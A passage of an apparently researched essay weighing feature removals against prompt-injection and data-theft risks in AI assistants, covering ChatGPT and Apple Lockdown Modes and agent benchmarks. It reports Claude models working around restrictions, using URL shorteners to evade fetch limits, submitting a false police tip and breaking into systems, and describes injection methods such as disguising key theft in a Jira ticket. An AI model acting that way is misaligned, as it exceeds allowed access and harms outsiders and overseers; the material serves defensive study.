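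Security probably played little part in OpenAI's decision to retire plugins. Custom GPTs could still connect to outside services through a feature called actions, and OpenAI kept plugins running for almost ten months after Rehberger's demonstration. By contrast, it disabled Browse with Bing within about a week of users noticing the paywall problem, though this may be partly because that problem was already happening in ordinary use. Some details of the new design did reduce the risk. The person who built a GPT chose its services, so users were less likely to create a dangerous combination by accident, and ChatGPT asked for permission before it sent data to a service. But OpenAI could have made these changes to plugins if security had been the only concern.

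In October 2025 OpenAI introduced apps, which can display their own interactive screens inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, apps run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user to consent to them. This keeps the connection but limits what an app can send through it, so the protection depends on how well the sandbox recognizes unexpected communications and how carefully the user reads the request.

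Other products leave more to the user. A connector links an assistant to a service such as an email account or a company's support requests. After Zenity Labs demonstrated the support-ticket attack on Cursor, Cursor's maker also recommended reviewing each connector before installing it. A review would not have revealed anything wrong in this case, because the connector was a legitimate link to Jira, a popular program for tracking work, and the malicious text arrived later in a customer's ticket. The ticket's instructions were to find a "rotten apple", described as a long piece of text beginning with certain letters. They didn't mention a secret key, presumably because models often refuse direct requests to steal keys.

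Reviewing connectors protects against dishonest developers. A sandbox or an allow-list also limits the damage when an honest service passes on untrusted text. Neither approach makes it safe to combine all three conditions for data theft in one assistant. People who need all three can at least divide the work between agents. Saxton suggests saving web pages to disk and having a second agent read them, with no ability to run commands, change files or use the network.

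### Anthropic takes its tests offline

In October 2026 Anthropic removed web access from its own tests. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits in its fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

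In the best-known case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages let the public send tips to the police.

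Most of these cases needed no attacker. PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, summarizes the findings in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Typically the model could not finish a task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The tasks that Anthropic described in detail were harmless, such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. The use of URL shorteners is especially relevant to browsing limits, because a shortener redirects a short address to a longer one and can hide where a request will end up. Vendors designed their address rules to stop strangers who manipulate the model, but the rules also have to work when the model itself tries to bypass them.

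Anthropic had first tried a narrower measure. On August 31, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced a classifier that monitors for attempts by models to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But a test like the one with the police form was supposed to use real websites, so a check for unexpected internet access might not have stopped it.

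On October 9 Anthropic said it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could monitor and control its agents. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that Anthropic did not yet consider its alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended, sufficient for web search and computer use. Anthropic removed access because it could not yet correct its agents' behavior, and vendors have done the same in response to prompt injection.

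Keeping tests offline protects outsiders only if the connection is actually cut. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude broke into other organizations' systems. In each, Anthropic's testing partner had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 test records and missed one of the four. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A firewall that blocks every outgoing connection would protect outsiders better than an instruction or a setting that someone can get wrong.

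Working offline also makes tests less realistic. Engineers can build imitation websites or save copies of real ones, but they will mostly include dangers they already have in mind. Few would have thought to include a police tip form in a test about inventing tasks for web pages. An imitation site may also lack the broken links, changing prices and unhelpful error messages that lead a model to look for workarounds. Since such workarounds were the main problem Anthropic found, offline tests could make its models look better behaved than they are. A model may also act differently if it detects that a site is fake.

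Imitation sites let testers repeat exactly the same test on two models, which is impossible on a live website that changes every day. Testers can also let a model submit a false tip and see how far it goes, without wasting a detective's time. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which sites and actions were allowed might have prevented some of the failures. But it recognizes that people give Claude ambiguous tasks every day, so a test that spells out every limit would be easier than ordinary use.

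The suspension applies to Anthropic's internal evaluations, but customers can still use Claude on the live web. A problem that offline tests miss may first appear on a customer's computer, where Anthropic has less control over what the model can reach. The best compromise is probably to run most tests on imitation sites and a few on real sites whose owners have agreed to take part, with a person approving any action that submits a form or changes data.

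## Restricted modes that users choose

Anthropic took its tests offline but left live web access on for its customers. A vendor can also restrict a risky feature for only some customers, by letting those with the most to lose turn it off while most people keep it. Apple did this in 2022 with a setting called Lockdown Mode, meant to protect iPhone owners from spyware. OpenAI introduced a setting with the same name in 2026 to protect ChatGPT users from data theft through prompt injection.

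### How ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode works

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode on February 13 for organizations with ChatGPT Enterprise or the versions for education, healthcare and teachers. OpenAI intended it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and said most users did not need it. On June 4, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. By then it also recommended the mode for times when users are willing to give up some functions for stricter limits.

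The features it limits include deep research, which reads many web pages and writes a report; agent mode, which operates a browser to carry out tasks; and Canvas, a workspace for editing documents and code. The table gives the current list, from OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, and shows how each feature could deliver private text to an attacker.

| What the mode limits | How data could get out | What still works |
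|---|---|---|
| Live browsing | ChatGPT opens a web address that contains private text | Reading saved copies of pages |
| Images in answers | The user's browser requests an image whose address contains private text | Uploading images and generating new ones |
| Deep research | ChatGPT opens many outside pages while it works | Ordinary search of saved pages |
| Agent mode | The agent opens pages or submits forms | Chat without the agent |
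| Canvas networking | Code written by the model contacts a server | Canvas without network access |
| File downloads | The request for a file contains private text | Analysis of files the user uploads |
| Live app access and app actions (personal accounts) | A query or message to an outside service contains private text | Some apps that search data already copied to OpenAI |

OpenAI calls the limits deterministic, meaning ordinary software enforces them without relying on a model to detect suspicious requests. Where OpenAI could not give a strong guarantee of this kind, it turned the whole feature off.

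Lockdown Mode limits browsing more strictly than OpenAI's usual rule for web addresses, which lets an agent open publicly indexed pages live. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads a copy that OpenAI saved earlier, so an attacker's server receives no request. Because these copies go out of date and some pages have none, ChatGPT may miss this morning's news or quote last week's price.

Lockdown Mode similarly restricts apps on personal accounts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* explains that ChatGPT could still use connectors whose data OpenAI had already copied, because searching the copy does not send a live request to the outside service. Users lose ChatGPT's personal finance and shopping features, which depend on live connections. Lockdown Mode also turns off Developer Mode, which lets people connect their own tools.

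### What the mode leaves open

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can still read hostile instructions in a saved web page or an uploaded file, and it may follow them. The hidden line in a job applicant's CV would work as well as before, because that attack doesn't need to send any data out.

The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so Codex users have to check those settings separately. They can turn off internet access or allow only certain sites and types of request.

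In workplaces where administrators manage ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode does not switch off all apps, because some of the organization's work may depend on them. Administrators decide which apps remain available, so the executives for whom OpenAI first built the mode rely on their administrators to choose well, while someone with a free account gets the app restrictions automatically.

OpenAI advises administrators against allowing apps they do not trust and, even in trusted apps, against allowing actions that change something if an outsider might see the result. For example, an agent that can comment on a public software project could post a password there, whereas a private draft would be visible only to its owner. OpenAI considers reading from a trusted app less risky, but reading still gives the model private data that an attacker may want. As a safeguard against mistakes, the Lockdown Mode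 role overrides others, so a second role with wider permissions does not restore a blocked action.

People with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat with a couple of clicks. This lets them get live information when they need it and leaves their other chats protected. But an attacker could use a malicious file to ask the user to turn the mode off, much as attackers used macro documents to ask people to click "Enable Content". ChatGPT's memory also stays on and carries details between chats, so an unprotected chat may contain things the user said in a protected one.

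TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that researchers had found a gap in a display feature that Lockdown Mode left on, and that OpenAI had closed the gap. An attacker needs only one route to an outside server, so blocking most routes may do little against someone who finds the one that remains. OpenAI has to look for such routes even in features that seem unrelated to the web, and check again with each new feature. It acknowledges that data could still escape through apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

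### Labels for everyone else

OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels alongside Lockdown Mode. The labels appear in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex next to features whose risks the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the screen where a developer turns on internet access, along with an explanation of what will change and when access is appropriate.

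People are less likely to click past a label on a settings screen out of habit than the old macro warning, because they see the label when they turn a feature on, not every time they open a document. Users still have to judge a risk that security specialists find hard to estimate. OpenAI also offers the labeled features as optional early access, outside its standard warranties, so customers who turn one on accept more of the risk themselves.

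OpenAI says it will remove a label once its protections have improved enough for general use. The labels could become a useful public record of which problems OpenAI considers unsolved, as long as it does not remove them too early.

### Apple's Lockdown Mode

Apple announced Lockdown Mode in July 2022 and described it as an extreme, optional measure for the "very few" users worried about spyware (Fortune, 2022). It released the mode that September with iOS 16, the iPhone's operating system, and added more restrictions a year later. The mode is mainly meant to protect against mercenary spyware, which private companies develop and sell to governments. The best-known example is Pegasus, made by NSO Group. Some of this spyware can take over a phone without the owner tapping anything.

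Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* lists the restrictions. The Messages app blocks most attachments other than certain images, videos and audio, and does not show link previews. FaceTime blocks calls from anyone the user has not called in the past 30 days. The phone won't use 2G, an old and weakly protected type of mobile connection, or automatically join insecure Wi-Fi networks. It must be unlocked to connect to a computer. Ordinary phone calls, plain text messages and emergency calls still work.

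Lockdown Mode turns off some web technologies in Safari, Apple's browser. Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* gives the example of just-in-time compilation, in which the browser translates a page's JavaScript into machine code while the page runs. This makes pages faster, but the translation is complicated, and attackers have often found flaws in it. Users can exempt a website they trust.

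Apple's restricted mode mostly blocks the ways spyware can get into a phone, because spyware that has taken control can usually find a way to send data out. OpenAI's mode blocks the ways data can be sent out, because OpenAI cannot keep hostile text away from a model that reads emails and web pages.

Apple's restrictions mostly apply to its own apps. Someone who can't open a document in Messages may be able to receive it in another messaging app, such as Signal. Leaving this gap may be sensible, even if it makes the restrictions less effective. Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Experiencing Apple's Lockdown Mode*, think Apple concentrated on its own apps because they have special permissions that other companies' apps lack, so an attacker gains more by breaking into them.

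### Whether it stops spyware

In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device with Lockdown Mode turned on. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) adds that the head of Amnesty International's security lab had seen no evidence of one either. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, reported in *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) that Apple's position had not changed by August.

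This record is limited evidence that the mode works, because investigators can count only the infections they find, and few of the people they examine may have been using the mode. If one target in a hundred used it and it gave no protection, investigators would expect to find two phones with the mode on among 200 infected phones, and they would find none about 13% of the time.

Evidence from individual attacks is more convincing. Citizen Lab confirmed at least two cases in which Lockdown Mode blocked an attack, one with Pegasus and one with a rival product, Predator. Google researchers also found spyware that stopped its attack if it detected the mode, apparently to avoid leaving traces. A failed attack can expose methods that were expensive to develop, so the mode may deter some attackers even when they could bypass it.

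In November 2026 a team of hackers called Calif posted a video of an iPhone 18 Pro it had hacked with Lockdown Mode on. *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* (Adorno, 2026) reports that the attack required someone to accept a file on the phone. Calif has been reporting the flaws it finds to Apple and has not published the details of this one. The video proves that a phone in Lockdown Mode can be hacked, but it doesn't contradict what Apple said in March, because the hack was not a spyware infection.

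Spyware is also a concern for more people than "very few" might suggest. Apple warns customers when it suspects that spyware has targeted them. Citizen Lab reported in August that people in 110 countries had recently received such warnings, and *Apple Sent Out iPhone Spyware Alerts In 99 Countries* (deCourville, 2026) describes another round in early November. Citizen Lab passes on the advice that anyone who receives a warning should turn on Lockdown Mode. The warnings are a good way to reach people who need the mode, but they come only after Apple suspects an attack.

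### Living with the restrictions

Mader used an iPhone in Lockdown Mode for three months in 2023 and kept a daily journal. For much of that time the phone felt so normal that the mode "could as well not be active". Problems were occasional but sometimes serious. On a hiking trip, the map vanished from the website showing the route, so Mader had to rely on a friend to navigate. Exempting the website would have brought the map back, but Apple's warning discouraged it.

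Messages did not open PDF or Word files, and Mader could not make an exception for one file or sender. The only option was to turn off Lockdown Mode for the whole phone. Mader and colleagues worry that someone who regularly receives important documents might turn it off and never turn it back on. OpenAI's switch for a single chat handles this better. The FaceTime restriction could also be awkward for journalists, who often need to take calls from people they have never called.

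Some Lockdown Mode restrictions caused trouble without an obvious security benefit. The phone repeatedly showed messages that it was not sharing Screen Time data with Mader's family group, and Mader found no way to stop them. When an app failed to sell Mader a transit ticket, Lockdown Mode seemed a likely cause, but the app itself was faulty. Users of Claude's restricted browsing tool can also mistakenly blame its restrictions for unrelated faults.

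This was one computer scientist's experience with iOS 16 and 17, and Mader was not a likely spyware target. A journalist under surveillance might tolerate more inconvenience or depend more on the blocked features. Apple may also have changed some details since.

Mader and colleagues had no figures for how many people use the mode, but strongly suspected that few do. Most devices could run it, since 94.4% had iOS 16 or later. But people first have to know that it exists, then find it at the bottom of a settings menu, confirm their choice twice, enter a passcode and restart the phone. Many people at risk also have other worries. In a 2020 study that Mader and colleagues cite, only five of 50 Black Lives Matter activists mentioned concerns about hacking or flaws in their devices.

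### Choice or safe defaults

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode but pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect people from data theft by a determined attacker. Willison later added a comment from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who said the mode was "not meant for everyone". Stuckey thought the loss of function was worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle.

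In the comment, Stuckey explains who should use the mode but does not dispute Willison's inference. OpenAI had already conceded much of the point in February, when it said that existing safeguards did not fully address the risks of some network features. ChatGPT has other protections by default, such as the Safe Url check. OpenAI also advises ordinary users of its agent to turn off apps they don't need, avoid sensitive logins and log out when they finish. The disagreement is therefore over whether the remaining risk is acceptable for people who will never open the security settings.

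There are good reasons to leave the choice to users. Many people ask ChatGPT only about public information and have not connected an inbox or private files. If OpenAI turned the mode on for everyone, these users would lose deep research and agent mode and gain little protection. Some would probably switch to a rival assistant, which might be less safe. Most of the data leaks in AI assistants described so far were also demonstrations by researchers, so OpenAI has some grounds for thinking that most users are not yet in much danger.

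But Apple's reason for making its mode optional applies less well to ChatGPT. Pegasus is expensive and its buyers choose their targets, so most iPhone owners are unlikely to encounter it. By contrast, someone attacking AI assistants can send the same malicious email to thousands of people for almost nothing and wait to see whose assistant follows the instructions in it. Anyone who lets an assistant read their email is a possible victim, prominent or not.

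Office macros provide the best evidence that defaults matter. For almost six years Microsoft's optional block protected the organizations that turned it on, but criminals largely abandoned macros only after Microsoft announced that it would block them by default.

Users also can't choose a restricted mode for anyone else. Attackers used Pegasus to target several people close to the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, including his fiancée, shortly before and after his murder in 2018. Even if Apple's Lockdown Mode had existed then and Khashoggi had used it, it would not have protected their phones or the messages he sent them. Similarly, an executive may use ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode while their assistant, who has access to the same files, does not.

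A protection that few people use can draw attention to those who do. Mader and colleagues cite a demonstration that a website can detect whether a visitor's iPhone is in Lockdown Mode. When few people use the mode, having it on may suggest that the visitor has something to hide, which it would not if everyone used it.

Mader and colleagues don't recommend that Apple turn on every restriction for everyone, because all users would then face the same broken websites and blocked files. Apple would do better to consider each restriction separately. Stopping devices from automatically joining insecure Wi-Fi networks inconveniences most people very little, so Apple could reasonably make that the default. Blocking PDF files in Messages for everyone would be much harder to justify. Vendors of AI assistants have already removed some features for all users, as GitHub did with images in Copilot Chat.

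OpenAI could also make the default depend on what a chat contains. ChatGPT could use only saved web pages whenever it has access to someone's email or private files, and keep live browsing in other chats. Users could still override this for a single chat. Most people would keep the live web for everyday questions, and those who connected an inbox would be protected without having to find a setting. But memory can bring private details into almost any chat, so OpenAI would have to keep memories out of chats with live browsing or accept that an attacker might steal them.

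## Measuring what a removal costs

Whether OpenAI should apply Lockdown Mode's restrictions to every ChatGPT user depends on how much those users would lose. Researchers have measured such losses for browser features and, since 2024, for AI agents. Nearly all of them count failed tasks, which leaves out other drawbacks of removing a feature.

### Four kinds of cost

The most obvious loss is a task that the user can no longer do, such as opening a form in an older version of Mosaic without XSLT. Testers can count these failures by trying the same tasks with and without the feature.

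Some tasks still work after a feature is removed but take longer. For example, someone who wants Claude to check 40 sources has to paste in the addresses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging a restriction by the delay it adds, the burden on users and the harmless requests it blocks, as well as by the attacks it prevents. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to do this.

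Some of the harm from removing a feature falls on a few users who depend heavily on it, such as the company whose routers use XSLT for their control pages. Harm to so few users barely changes an average over all users.

Finally, some users switch to something less safe, like the Microsoft customer who fell back on Internet Explorer's old code. This is probably the hardest effect to measure, because the vendor sees only that people have stopped using the feature, which would also happen if the removal had worked.

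### The 2017 browser study

The most thorough attempt to weigh a browser's features against their risks is by Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017), in *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*. They took 1,392 functions and properties that Firefox offered to web pages and sorted them into 74 standards, which are published sets of related functions, such as those for 3D graphics or for finding the user's location.

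They wrote a browser extension that could block any of these standards. It replaced each blocked function with a dummy object that accepted any request and did nothing, so the rest of the page's code could continue. Deleting the function would have crashed many pages whose code called it, even if they didn't need the result.

For each standard, they picked up to 40 sites at random from those among the 10,000 most popular that used it. Two undergraduates, working separately, then visited each site twice. On the first visit they had a normal browser and one minute to do as much as they could. On a shopping site, that meant searching for products, putting them in the cart and starting to check out. On the second visit the extension blocked the standard, and they tried to do the same things again. They scored the result from 1 to 3:

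- 1 meant that they noticed no difference.
- 2 meant that something had changed but they could still do everything.
- 3 meant that they could not finish what they had done before, which counted as a broken site.

The two students spent more than 500 hours on the work and gave the same score 96.74% of the time. Snyder and colleagues estimated how much of the web needed a standard by multiplying the share of tests in which blocking it broke the site by the share of sites that used it. Blocking over 60% of the standards had no noticeable effect, but more than 60% of sites needed a basic standard for changing a page's text and appearance.

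They scored risk in three ways. They counted the vulnerabilities reported in each standard since 2010 and found 175 across 39 standards. They searched five years of academic research and found 20 papers describing attacks that exploited 23 standards. They also counted the lines of Firefox code that existed only to support each standard, because complicated code tends to contain more flaws.

WebGL, the 3D graphics standard, had the most vulnerabilities, with 31, including 22 serious ones. Fewer than 1% of sites needed it. WebGL had also allowed Google to drop the Unity and Google Earth plugins by replacing them, so some of the risk had moved from the plugins to WebGL.

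Snyder and colleagues then put together two sets of standards to block and had the students test both on 330 sites.

| | 15 standards blocked | 45 standards blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Past vulnerabilities in the blocked code | 52.0% | 71.9% |
| Code specific to the standards | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| Popular sites broken | 7.1% | 15.7% |
| Less popular sites broken | 3.9% | 11.6% |

With 15 standards blocked, 94.7% of the measured sites still worked. NoScript, an extension that by default blocks all JavaScript from unfamiliar sites, broke more than 40%. Blocking the first 15 standards also covered more of the past vulnerabilities for each site broken than blocking another 30, which covered about 20 percentage points more and broke roughly another 8% of sites.

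The 52.0% is a share only of the vulnerabilities that Snyder and colleagues could tie to one of the 74 standards. They started with about 1,500 reported vulnerabilities in Firefox, most of which were in other parts of the browser, such as the code that lays out pages. The 15 standards accounted for 89 vulnerabilities, or about 6% of the total. Blocking those standards would have caused little disruption but left most of Firefox's attack surface in place.

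### What one-minute visits miss

The students never logged in to a site, and the test left out activities such as video calls and messages between users. Snyder and colleagues had good reasons for this, since people spend less than a minute on most pages and have the least reason to trust a site they are visiting for the first time. But people probably get much of the web's value from the few sites where they have accounts and spend hours.

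Because the test excluded video calls, it could hardly have found sites that break without WebRTC, the standard for voice and video calls. No site broke in the test, and WebRTC had 15 past vulnerabilities, so the results make it look like an ideal candidate for removal.

Snyder and colleagues' follow-up suggests that the short visits missed other things too. They blocked the larger set of standards and tried three complicated web applications. YouTube needed three of the blocked standards to work properly, Google's document editor needed two, and Google Maps needed one to plan a route from Chicago to New York. In the one-minute tests, five of those six standards had a break rate of zero and the sixth had a rate below 1%. Three of the six are also in the smaller set of 15.

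The scoring also hides delays. If a task took twice as long without a feature but the student still finished it within the minute, the site counted as working. The students' high agreement shows that they judged sites consistently, but both could have overlooked the same thing.

The dummy objects make it hard to say how a real removal would compare. When a browser maker deletes a function, pages that call it without checking that it exists may crash, which the extension prevented. But pages that do check, and have a fallback, would have found the dummy and not used the fallback, so the test may have broken some sites that would still work after a real removal.

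### AgentDojo and the tool filter

Testers can give an AI agent a whole task and check whether it finishes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used test of this kind for prompt injection. It simulates an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets 97 tasks, such as paying a bill that is stored in a file. An attacker hides instructions in the text the agent will read, to achieve goals such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing tasks with attacker goals gives 629 attack cases.

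The test measures the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed. An ordinary program calculates these from the agent's answer and the final state of the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a good injection might fool it too.

The tool filter, one of the defenses tested, removes features for a single task. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model picks the tools it will need for the user's request. If the user wants a summary of their emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading email but loses the one for sending it. A hidden instruction then can't make the agent forward the inbox to a stranger, however persuasive it is.

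With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 47.7% of attacks succeeded without a defense and 7.5% with the filter. The filter also raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 50.0% to 56.3%. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) re-scored the published results on 76 of the tasks and found that the filter did not reduce task completion when there was no attack. The agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

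The removal appeared to have no drawbacks on these tasks, which suited it. They took about three and a half steps on average, and the agent could nearly always tell from the request which tools it would need. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that the filter fails when the agent needs the result of one step to choose the next. It also can't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, which was true of 17% of their cases. For example, an agent that can send money to pay a bill can also send money to a thief.

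### CaMeL

Debenedetti and others followed AgentDojo in 2025 with CaMeL, which lets the agent keep its tools but changes how it uses them. The model turns the user's request into a short program before it processes any untrusted text. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before each tool call. An email can supply a value for the program, such as a date, but it can't add a step.

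According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), the agent solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do. In return, CaMeL provides security that comes from its design and can be proved, whereas a filter that looks for suspicious text can only be measured by its success rate against attacks somebody has tried.

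### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Both defenses did far worse when the tasks became less predictable. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, set in online shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks take about seven steps on average and involve three applications. Each also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent that ignores all third-party instructions will fail.

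GPT-4o completed 32 of the 60 tasks without a defense. With the tool filter it completed only five, because the filter had removed tools it later needed. With CaMeL it completed none, and neither did the three other models in the main comparison. Attack success fell from 37.8% to 4.2% with the filter and to zero with CaMeL, but the zero means little because an agent that completes no tasks is of little use.

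DRIFT, which also starts from a plan but can approve changes to it, kept 18 of the 60 tasks and held attack success to 0.8%. This suggests that an agent can be flexible and fairly safe, although DRIFT lost almost half of what GPT-4o could do.

Li and colleagues designed their test to expose this weakness, so the results overstate the loss for an agent that mostly does routine work. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask scored badly. A real product could ask the user before adding a tool, which might have turned some of the failures into delays.

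How much a filter reduces task completion depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a fifth of an agent's work is open-ended, like the tasks in AgentDyn, and the rest is like AgentDojo. Based on both sets of GPT-4o results, the agent would complete about 64% of its tasks without the filter and 57% with it. If half the work were open-ended, the figures would be about 60% and 39%. These are rough estimates, but they show why a vendor can't rely on a single test to measure how much a restriction reduces task completion. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests without long, changing tasks give a false sense of both security and usefulness.

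### Finer restrictions

Shavit tried to find out which parts of a restriction bring enough benefit to justify their drawbacks. A model reads the user's request and writes a plan that lists the permitted tools, limits on how the agent may use them, and sometimes the order of the steps. Ordinary software then checks every action against the plan. Writing the plan takes a few seconds per task, and each check takes a few millionths of a second, so the delay is negligible.

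The list of tools alone cut attack success on AgentDojo from 45.7% to about 10%, but it also blocked 16.2% of harmless tasks. Many of the blocked actions only looked something up in the user's own files or messages. Exempting those lookups reduced the blocked tasks to 8.8% and let no additional attacks through at the step where the harm occurs. Adding limits on how the agent used each tool cut attack success to 4.3% without blocking more tasks, though the software now flagged at least one action for review in a quarter of tasks. Also enforcing the order of steps cut attack success only to 2.0% and raised the blocked tasks to 23.2%. As in the browser study, the last few points of protection reduced the agent's usefulness by far the most per point.

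Shavit calculated these figures from records of earlier runs, without running the agent again, and so assumed that an agent gives up when the software blocks an action. This may overstate both how safe the defense is and how much it interferes with users' tasks. A real agent might find another way to finish the user's task or, as Claude Code did when it used curl, to carry out the attacker's.

How much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness depends on its quality as well as its strictness. *CT0* (2026) tested two versions of a model that guards an agent, on 32 AgentDojo tasks and 64 attacks. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 tasks and 16 attacks succeeded. One version reduced successful attacks to four, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. With the other, two attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks.

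### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use fixed attacks written without knowledge of the defense. *AutoDojo* (2026) added adaptive attacks, which change in response to what works. The model DeepSeek-v4-Pro resisted more than 90% of the fixed attacks by itself. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped the rest, but it cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of more than a third. Adaptive attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases with the filter in place, so a persistent attacker could undo part of the protection.

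*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found this pattern. Once attackers adapted, their attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defenses that had done best against fixed attacks. Those defenses include Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, which had done well in Li and colleagues' test because it could still finish tasks.

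The table summarizes the main results. The tests used different models and attacks, so each row compares an agent only with its own undefended version.

| Defense and test | Tasks completed, without and with the defense | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Tool filter, AgentDojo (Shavit) | 67.1%, 69.7% | 45.7%, 6.5% |
| Tool filter, AgentDyn (Li and colleagues) | 53.3%, 8.3% | 37.8%, 4.2% |
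| CaMeL, AgentDyn (Li and colleagues) | 53.3%, 0% | 37.8%, 0% |
| DRIFT, AgentDyn (Li and colleagues) | 53.3%, 30.0% | 37.8%, 0.8% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo (*AutoDojo*) | 89.5%, 54.4% | Under 10%, 0% (fixed attacks) |
| Costlier guard, AgentDojo (*CT0*) | 71.9%, 40.6% | 25.0%, 6.3% |
| Cheaper guard, AgentDojo (*CT0*) | 71.9%, 68.8% | 25.0%, 3.1% |

There is also less for a defense to prevent in newer models. In Shavit's small live trial with GPT-5.2, the agent followed none of 20 injections without any defense. But 20 attempts are too few to rule out a success rate as high as 14%, and the attack was old. Determined attackers still succeed. In a three-week contest described in Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised you'd never know*, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro,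 and participants kept succeeding at about the same rate until the end.

### A break-even rule

To decide whether a removal is worthwhile, a vendor or customer has to put the losses and the protection on the same scale. Four quantities are enough for a rough answer, each in dollars per year:

- *A* is the loss expected from attacks through the feature.
- *d* is the share of that loss that returns by other routes after the removal, so it is a fraction and not an amount.
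- *V* is the value that users get from the feature.
- *S* is the part of that value that substitutes recover.

With the feature, users gain *V* and lose *A*. Without it, they gain *S* and still lose *dA*. Removal therefore pays if *S* − *dA* is greater than *V* − *A*, which rearranges to:

*A*(1 − *d*) > *V* − *S*

The left side is the loss that the removal really prevents, and the right side is the value that users really lose.

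In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company's assistant can open live web pages. Each year 1,000 malicious pages or emails reach the assistant, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $20,000, so *A* is $400,000. Live browsing saves staff time worth $300,000. If the company turns it off, saved copies of pages recover $180,000 of that, leaving a loss of $120,000.

| Invented case | *A* | *d* | *A*(1 − *d*) | *V* − *S* | Result of removal |
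|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attacks return by other routes | $400,000 | 0.2 | $320,000 | $120,000 | Gains $200,000 |
| Most attacks return by other routes | $400,000 | 0.8 | $80,000 | $120,000 | Loses $40,000 |
| Staff switch to a less safe assistant | $400,000 | 1.1 | −$40,000 | $120,000 | Loses $160,000 |
| A better model resists all but 0.2% of attacks | $40,000 | 0.2 | $32,000 | $120,000 | Loses $88,000 |

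Only *d* changes across the first three cases, and the answer reverses once *d* passes 0.7. It can exceed 1, because people who switch to a riskier tool may end up worse off than before. The last case shows that a removal can be right one year and wrong the next if the model improves and the feature's value stays the same.

*d* is also the hardest of the four to estimate. Proofpoint's 2022 counts, in which container and shortcut campaigns rose by more than macro campaigns fell, would suggest a value near 1 in the short run, but they measure campaigns, not losses. Tests with adaptive attacks help a little because they show whether attackers can get around a defense within one product, but they don't show whether attackers would move to a different product or to ordinary phishing.

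*A* is uncertain too. It would differ seventeenfold between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's contest. A company should also be wary of relying on an average if a single theft could ruin it. The most useful step may be to calculate the break-even value of *d* and consider whether the real value is likely to be higher.

A positive result doesn't make removal the best choice, because a redesign may do better. For example, Shavit's exemption for lookups preserved more of the agent's value than the stricter version and let through no more harmful actions, so it is the better option however much damage a successful attack would do.

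### Why average use misleads

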